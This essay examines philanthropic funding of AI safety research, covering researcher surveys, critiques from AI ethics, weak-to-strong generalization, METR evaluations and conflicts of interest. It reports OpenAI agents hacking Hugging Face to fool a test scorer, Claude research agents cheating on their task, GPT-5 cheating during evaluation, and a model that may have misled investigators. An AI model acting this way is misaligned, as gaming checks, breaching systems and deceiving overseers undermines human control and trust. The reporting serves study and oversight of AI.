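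AI Impacts also gave non-respondents in 2024 a link to explain why they declined. Only 12 people used it. Two of them feared the effects of such research, and one worry was that long-term risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve people are too few to represent thousands, but a survey about AI's future may well miss some of the people who most dislike the subject.

### What the 72% agreed to

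A researcher can say that society should prioritise safety more without giving up any of her own funding or changing what she works on. The question includes no cost or competing use for the money.

The survey's definition of safety research also covers so many kinds of work that people with very different worries can give the same answer. In 2023 the organisers showed some respondents a definition with an extra example, research on reducing bias in AI models, and it made no significant difference to their answers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which people can support without any interest in catastrophe, and 68% of its respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority. Support that hardly changes with the definition looks more like general goodwill towards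 safety than an endorsement of what Coefficient Giving or Jaan Tallinn pays for. Time's article *Katja Grace* overstated the findings when it reported that researchers "all agree" that safety research should be prioritised.

"More than now" also meant something different in each survey, because donors' spending on safety grew many times over while the surveys were running. Yet the share of researchers who wanted more kept rising. They may have thought the danger was growing faster than the response, or they may not have known how much anyone was spending. None of the published results includes a sum, so a donor can't tell from the 72% whether $1 billion a year is too little.

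A second set of questions is more relevant to the funders' argument. It summarises a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than those other problems, and the case made by funders who rely on importance, neglectedness and tractability depends on its being more valuable.

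### How worried are they?

Researchers have moved towards the funders' view of how important the danger is. The surveys ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the general version of this question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the average was 18.3%. Among researchers who had thought little about the subject, the 2023 median was also 5%, so enthusiasts did not produce the overall figure for that year.

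These numbers are rough. In 2024, respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation, their answer was 2098, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and her colleagues warn that researchers know a lot about AI but have no special skill in forecasting. The safest reading is that about half of the respondents consider the risk too large to ignore.

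Existential risk is still not what worries AI researchers most. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer, though AI Impacts points out that the response rate was 4%. The results are compatible anyway, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.

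Specialists in AI risk are more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them, nearly all with at least two years' experience in the subject, about 24 kinds of risk. The panel judged that 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nothing changed, and that cost-effective precautions would reduce this number to five, according to the press release carried by GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe. People who think AI dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so the panel's answers are weak evidence of opinion in the wider field. But the drop from 18 risks to five implies that these specialists think much of the danger is preventable.

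### From opinions to papers

Researchers' publications have changed much less than their opinions. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated in *The State of Global AI Safety Research* (2024) that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over that period, but other AI research also grew quickly. The observatory's 2025 update, *Still a Drop in the Bucket*, again put the share at about 2%. The observatory uses software to decide which papers concern safety, so the exact figure depends on the software's criteria. Frontier developers also leave much of what they learn about safety unpublished.

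AI safety is better established at conferences than it was in 2015. AAAI, a large general AI conference, has hosted a regular workshop on safe AI since 2019 and gave alignment its own track in 2025. Also in 2025, the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference, in Paris. Researchers now disagree about details, as they do in an established subject. *Expert Survey*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of safety and security research. They rated ways of monitoring AI systems and detecting danger early among the most promising.

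Funders paid for some of this growth. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, began with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. A university group that exists because of a foundation's money shows that the money attracted researchers, but it isn't independent evidence that the argument convinced them.

Grant applications have the same weakness as evidence. Safety programmes have drawn far more applicants than they could fund since the 2015 round, but some applicants may only have relabelled work they were already doing. The programmes also offered different sums to different people, so comparing their application numbers doesn't show a trend. The mathematicians and economists who have joined the Alignment Project are better evidence, because they had plenty of problems to work on in their own fields, though grants attracted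 them too.

### The objection from AI ethics

The most sustained criticism comes from researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the poor treatment of the workers who label training data. These harms have victims who can describe what happened to them. The critics argue that money and political attention are limited, so donors who direct both towards a hypothetical catastrophe leave less for people AI is already hurting. They also object that a small group of donors decides what "safety" means. If it means preventing the loss of control of a superintelligence, it does not cover a welfare system that wrongly cuts off thousands of families.

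Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page editorial in *Science*, that the technical approach to safety was inadequate even for its own purposes. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a sociologist who had led the White House science office. They noted that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. For example, whether a perfectly obedient model makes anyone safer depends on who operates it. The editorial offers no data, but its point is hard to dispute and applies to future systems as much as to present ones.

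Gebru and Torres (2024) make the more radical argument that the ideas of seven overlapping movements inspire both the attempt to build artificial general intelligence and the campaign to make it safe. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who runs an independent AI research institute, and Émile Torres is a philosopher. Their paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, is named after their acronym for the movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They use published writings to trace the movements' ideas and membership back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century.

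The same donors have funded both AI safety research and AI development. Elon Musk paid for the first safety grants and helped to found OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's philosophy. They argue that a bridge or a drug can be tested against a stated purpose, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can test it adequately. They therefore favour building narrower systems that people can check.

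Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) shows why critics find longtermism alarming. If the future could hold 10^16 human lives, then reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives on average (10^16 × 10^−8). By that reasoning, a grant with an undetectable effect on extinction risk would be worth more than any programme for people alive today, even though no evidence could show if the grant had failed.

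In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues examine how such beliefs spread through online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these four settings support one another, so that a community with shared moral convictions also produces much of the knowledge that seems to justify those convictions. A student could read about AI risk on a forum, take advice from 80,000 Hours, win a fellowship and end up writing a forecast that appears on the same forum, all with money from one foundation. Karnofsky had worried about an echo chamber in 2016, before most of this existed. The study shows how a mistake could survive in such a community, but it doesn't establish that the community is mistaken.

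### How strong are the replies?

The historical part of Gebru and Torres' case is the easiest to answer, because an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, and many people now hold this one without belonging to any of the seven movements. The funders' case also doesn't depend on 10^16 future people. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million deaths on average, and reducing it by one percentage point would save an average of 80 million lives. That would give a donor who cares only about people alive today ample reason to pay for the reduction. This argument depends on the 10% being roughly right, and nobody knows whether it is.

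A second reply is that much of the work serves both groups. A tool that reads a model's internal activity might reveal that the model is lying to its user or using an applicant's sex to decide on a loan. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed several hundred mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found a wide range of practical work on current systems, including how to stop small changes to an input from fooling a model. They conclude that safety was never only about existential risk, and that presenting it that way drives away researchers who could help.

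This is a better defence of the field than of its funders. If so much safety research concerns ordinary faults in current systems, a foundation that favours research on scheming and superintelligence is supporting one part of the field, and Lazar and Nelson can still ask who chose that part. Counting papers by topic also does not show how much money each topic receives.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether long-term fears about AI crowd out present ones among the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and these present harms remained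 the greater concern throughout. The AI Impacts results fit this pattern, since the share of researchers who want more safety research has grown while false information remains at the top of their list of concerns.

But grants and ministers' time are limited in a way that worry is not, and the experiments don't show how they are divided. Dustin Moskovitz would probably not have spent his fortune on algorithmic fairness if he had never heard of superintelligence, so most of his money may not have been diverted from such work. Other donors are also paying for it. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, which promises $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, jobs, culture and other areas of life. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The critics therefore seem to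 be right that long-term funding is much larger than funding for other concerns, but wrong that it has left nothing for them. No one has measured the effect on officials' time or on what young researchers choose to study.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one group. If the groups were the same size and people chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%. The links between the groups also depend on very few people, with about 5% of the papers supplying more than 85% of the connections.

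Specialists in any subject tend to write with one another, and co-authorship doesn't capture people who read and use each other's work without collaborating. The split between safety and ethics researchers still matters for funders, because a method developed for one group's problems may never reach the other. Funders could change this cheaply by issuing a call for proposals that requires a safety researcher and an ethics researcher to apply together.

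### Researchers who reject the premise

Yann LeCun signed the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI, and has since become the best-known opponent of the fears behind much of the funding. In October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks that large language models don't really understand the physical world and can't plan properly, so scaling them up won't lead to human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligent machines wouldn't want to dominate anyone, because that drive comes from human evolution. He expects engineers to make advanced AI safe as they build it, just as they made jet engines reliable by working on real ones.

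The last argument resembles Andrew Ng's complaint that the research was premature, and it is weaker now that there are capable agents to study. The point about domination doesn't address the version of the risk that Open Philanthropy described in 2015, in which a system might resist being switched off only because it can't finish its task once it is off. LeCun's doubts about language models are more substantial. If he is right, a catastrophe may be further away and may involve a kind of system that today's research barely covers. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were able to do so without the understanding he says language models lack.

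Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public bodies adopt new tools slowly. That would give society time to find and correct problems. They favour policies that strengthen society's resilience over policies designed around a superintelligence. Their focus on resilience overlaps with the OpenAI Foundation's programme, although Zaremba thinks there are only a few years to build the defences.

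Some researchers who doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence still worry about AI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. Almost two-thirds also considered it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years. The largest group, 37.9%, saw malicious use by people as the main danger. A Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts also found them divided, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors put the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%, others thought the evidence for such a catastrophe very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate the risk.

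### Can research replace restraint?

Some of the people most worried about AI think that funding research is the wrong response, or at least far from enough. In January 2024 MIRI, which had received some of the 2015 grant money, said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would focus on persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, set out the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that developers train neural networks rather than design them, so engineers can't inspect a system's plans. Engineers also can't be sure that a system will keep the goals they specified once it can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore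 believe that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will kill everyone. Researchers might eventually solve these problems, but only if developers give them far more time than now planned.

Less extreme views can lead to a similar conclusion. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards systems they could not control. He argued that safety research had not kept pace and suggested temporary limits on new capabilities, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, acknowledged that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one, though he thought current models posed a low risk.

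The funders' own reasoning gives this argument much of its strength. Coefficient says that research groups need calendar time to grow, and that money cannot buy this time later. Suppose the necessary research will take ten years and developers will build the dangerous system in five. A larger budget might cut the research to eight years, which is still too long, while a rule delaying the system by five years would give every research group the time it needed. A safety grant might even make things worse if a company used the results to justify releasing its models sooner.

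A slowdown has its own problems. One company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and governments would need a reliable way to detect secret training. A long pause would also leave safety researchers without the newer models they want to study. Even a slowdown would require research into how to monitor compliance and when it is safe to continue. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and that consensus could not form without safety research.

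Donors can pay for both, as Tallinn does. The disagreement is mostly about how to divide the money and whether a well-funded research programme makes governments feel that someone is already dealing with the problem.

AI researchers as a whole have not backed slowing AI development. In the 2024 survey, 34% said a faster pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said a slower pace and 29% said the current one. Only 9% wanted progress to be much slower, up from 5% a year earlier. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% of the researchers wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. That poll had only 103 respondents and was specifically about the most powerful models, so it is weak evidence that opinion has changed, but it is the only one of these surveys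 taken after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

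## What has the money produced?

A grant for AI safety research can succeed in several ways. A developer might adopt a method the grantee invented, or a test might reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. A fellowship might turn a physics student into a safety researcher. An outside group might check a company's account of its own accident.

Judging what a grant achieved also requires knowing what would have happened without it. Suppose a grantee builds a tool for catching deceptive models and three developers start using it. If one of them would have built the same tool six months later, the grant only made it available sooner, but if nobody else was working on it, the grant can be credited with the tool itself. Outsiders can rarely tell which is the case, because developers don't publish all their research and nobody can observe a disaster that a good test prevented.

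### Weak teachers and strong students

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, but other researchers still build on one of its results. People may one day have to train AI systems to do work too complicated for any person to check. No such system existed to experiment on, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one as the system being trained.

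They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

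If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the perfectly taught copy 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would score 0. A higher score was plausible because a large model may already know how to do the task and need only a rough indication of what to do.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Encouraging GPT-4 to give confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. No method worked on every task, and results were particularly poor at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment may be too easy, because GPT-4 had learned from text by people far more capable than its teacher, while a superhuman system would have no text by superhuman authors to learn from.

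Later work has clarified when the method fails. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and traces them mainly to the quality of the teacher and the training goal. A student that trains too long on a weak teacher's labels starts to learn the teacher's mistakes.

In a follow-up at Anthropic, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both members of the original team, also worked on the study. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

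According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on code (0.47). The second-best method made results on code worse. Some agents cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it set the student model to ignore its teacher model. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

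One of the agents' methods made no clear difference when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system. Anthropic describes it in its summary as the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe the tested method as one that had scored only 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested on that model.

Three years of work have produced a useful measure and cheap experiments that anyone can repeat, but no demonstrated improvement in a commercial model. OpenAI paid for the first result from its own research budget, and a rival has done the most to build on it, as can happen with any public good.

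### Tests that developers use

Developers have adopted donor-funded tests more readily than donor-funded training methods. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do. According to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British governments were already using some of these benchmarks.

Claims of influence are often vague. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says the group's research has influenced safety practices at major AI companies, but does not name the companies or the practices.

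METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a more detailed record. It got its first large-scale funding through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organiser TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that the money would go towards testing how well AI systems act on their own, and helping companies and governments run such tests. METR's other supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. It doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, according to *METR*, its page on a donations website.

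METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the work takes a skilled person. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR also assessed whether the model might escape human control.

A model could deliberately do badly on a test to seem less capable. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the test results were misleading. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside the companies.

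Donors paid for methods that the leading developers now use, which is a success. How much safer the methods make people depends on what developers do with the results. A company can accept a test, publish the score and still release its model on schedule. Developers also test their own models, so the donors funded a second opinion from people the developers don't pay.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

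Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what the agents had been doing. Neither group had detected the attack, but both had staff who knew how to study AI agents' behaviour.

Donations had paid for this expertise. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36 million the previous November, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

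METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR staff and one Redwood researcher at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but returned twice and spent six days there. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of a break-in. When they pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. The three also analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

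The investigators found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how a cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers was not the main aim, though press reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers anyway, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

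On this explanation, securing the answers would not have removed the agents' motive, but removing the impossible tasks might have. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the company's safeguards were adequate or whether its fixes would work. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the report, and allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR said the cuts contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

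The investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' deceptions too kindly, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

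METR admits that while drafting it was conscious that a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the American transport safety board has, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't agree to it.

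Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so. OpenAI also had commercial alternatives, and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check some of its findings. But a commercial firm is normally paid by the company it investigates, and few would have had staff experienced in reading AI agents' reasoning. The investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which is too little time to recruit and train such a team. This supports the funders' argument for building organisations early.

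### Too much measuring?

In October 2024, a critic thought Open Philanthropy was paying for too much measurement and too little work on making AI systems safe. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* reports that evaluations and benchmarks accounted for 68% of the $28 million in technical grants the foundation had recorded that year.

The author downloaded the foundation's public list of grants, removed those for policy and sorted the rest by subject, usually by the grant's name alone, which the author acknowledges caused errors. By this count, grants for everything except evaluations fell 83%, from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. The author worried that researchers would learn exactly when dangerous systems had arrived but be unable to do anything about them.

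The post was probably about right on the amount going to evaluations. Its 68% of $28 million is $19 million in ten months, which is consistent with the $25 million that Open Philanthropy reported for agent benchmarks over the year. Most of the money came from a single request for proposals, so one decision greatly affected the percentage.

The total is less reliable. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, six times the sum in the post, though it covers more kinds of work and the whole year. $25 million is only 15% of that figure.

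The 2024 complaint also no longer describes Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants. Resolution's $160 million is for alignment research, and Redwood, which received more than $70 million, is known for work on AI control (ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to misbehave). Epoch AI's $68 million pays for benchmarks, data and research on the economics of AI. Even if all of Epoch's money counts as measurement, it is about 23% of the three grants combined. Coefficient Giving chose which grants to announce, so these may not be typical.

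### When a safety score measures something else

A benchmark can also mislead funders about progress. If larger models automatically score higher on a supposed safety test, a developer can build a larger model and advertise its higher score as a safety improvement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation between the models, so they used it as a single capability score.

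Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

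| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making decisions without discriminating | 0.33 |
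| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. A funder who paid for a higher TruthfulQA score might be paying for an improvement that the next, larger model would have brought anyway. The sycophancy results are more useful to a grantmaker because more capable models flattered their users more, so scaling alone would not have solved the problem.

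A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test could produce one too. Benchmarks with a high correlation can still be useful. For example, the Brier score, one measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, mostly reflects accuracy when researchers compare different models, but it can still show whether a technique has improved a single model.

The criticism also applies less to many of the evaluations that Open Philanthropy funded. A test of how well agents can hack should track capability, because it is meant to warn people when that ability becomes dangerous. It would be safetywashing only if someone presented a higher score as progress on safety.

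Funders could ask applicants to report how closely scores on a proposed benchmark correlate with models' general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for all new safety benchmarks. This check will matter more as AI systems take over some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude trained other models to score better on public tests for faults such as deception and sycophancy. An automated researcher that can try thousands of ideas will exploit a badly chosen measure much faster than a person would.

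### Where the fellows went

Most of the evidence on field-building comes from the programmes themselves. MATS, one of the largest AI safety fellowships, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In summer 2026 it offered 12 weeks of training with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. According to its call for applicants, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, 446 fellows have taken part over four years and have helped write more than 150 papers. MATS also reports that about 80% of former fellows now work directly on AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded safety start-ups, including Apollo Research.

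Advertisements give the most attractive figures, and the surveys behind them tend to reach people whose careers have gone well. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a 2025 survey with 123 responses and warns that it leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. It also notes that their opinions of how much MATS helped them are subjective.

Even a perfect survey of jobs would not show how many people would have entered the field without MATS. The 80% figure represents about 357 of 446 people. If 250 of them would have entered the field anyway, MATS added about 107. MATS could estimate this better by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they probably had similar skills and ambitions to those who got in. In 2026 it began reviewing applications centrally, which should make that comparison easier.

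Some MATS alumni work on making AI systems more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, based on a 2024 survey by MATS, lists three former fellows under AI capabilities. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. Another worked on both pretraining and alignment, and the third was in a programme for start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

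### Does safety money speed up AI?

Some people object that safety funding speeds up the development of dangerous systems, because developers hire people trained with the money and use the research it pays for to improve their products. Three alumni are too few to show a large effect on hiring, but the evidence that the research improves products is stronger.

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, then training the chatbots to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Burns and colleagues call this an alignment technique and a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. A chatbot that does what people ask is safer in some ways and much easier to sell. Burns and colleagues listed immediate usefulness as an advantage of their own approach, because a good way to train strong models with weak supervision would make today's models more convenient to align.

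Funders can reply that the relative speed of safety and capability research matters more than the speed of either alone. Suppose a dangerous system is 260 weeks away and the research needed to control it will take 300. A grant that brings the safety research forward by 30 weeks and the system by two would cut the shortfall from 40 weeks to 12. If it brought both forward by ten weeks, the shortfall would stay at 40 and everyone would have less time to prepare. Nobody can measure these effects to the week, but some kinds of work clearly carry less risk. Investigating an accident or protecting model weights does little to help anyone build a stronger model, while a better way to train models on people's preferences may help a great deal.

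A similar reply about staff is that anyone good enough for Anthropic's pretraining team could probably have got a similar job without a fellowship. That may be true, but funders who use this argument to play down their blame for those graduates must also accept little credit for graduates who were already heading for safety research.

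## Can research paid for by AI wealth stay independent?

METR and Redwood Research could investigate OpenAI's agents partly because neither relied on OpenAI for its budget. Their independence from the rest of the AI industry is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood, gives away the fortune of a couple who invested early in Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders have promised charities far more than Coefficient has spent in total. Research on AI developers may therefore end up being funded by people who own part of one of those companies, including research on that company and its competitors.

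### How money can bend research without an order

A funder can shape a field just by choosing between honest proposals. Suppose five researchers apply for grants to make the next generation of AI models safer, and five apply to study whether governments should forbid those models. A donor with shares in an AI company funds only the first five, perhaps because she sincerely finds their work more promising. Ten years later there are hundreds of papers on making models safer and very few on forbidding them. Every paper may be correct, but a minister who reads them all will get a lopsided view of the options.

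Researchers who already have a grant may censor themselves for fear of losing funding. Someone whose money runs out in June might soften a criticism of the funder's favourite company in April without the funder knowing. This fear has some basis. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) cancelled a grant in October 2026 and, according to Manifund, called the recipient's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A donor is entitled to withdraw money for that reason, but other grantees now have to guess which statements might put their own funding at risk.

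The hope of a job at a company can influence people it has never paid. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40% of Anthropic's first safety fellows later joined its staff, and that the company now has more than 5,000 employees. A student who wants to work there has a reason to pick a thesis topic that won't embarrass the company.

The funder's own investments create a more direct conflict. Suppose a foundation owns $5 billion of shares in a developer and pays $1 million for a study of whether the developer's next model is safe to release. If the study leads to a delay that lowers the share price by 2%, the foundation loses $100 million, a hundred times what the study cost. A long-term owner should still want to hear about dangers early, because a disaster would hurt the share price far more than a delay would. But it may prefer a private warning to a published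 paper or a new law.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla used public information to trace the funding of AI professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The result doesn't cover professors who disclose nothing, and it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. It also concerns company money, whereas foundations pay for most outside safety research. The paper's comparison with the tobacco industry is useful mainly as a warning about how funders can influence which topics get studied. Tobacco companies paid for respectable research into other causes of lung disease, which drew attention away from cigarettes.

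A donor's opinions can affect a grantee's independence in the same way as a donor's shares. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, thinks AI is advancing too fast. A grantee who came to believe that the danger from AI was small might worry about getting their grant renewed just as much as one who wanted to criticise Anthropic.

### Donors who backed the developers

The ties between safety donors and AI companies began in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic, mostly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough.

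Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes several other links between the company and effective altruism, including that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, so some of the journalism about these ties depends on the same donors.

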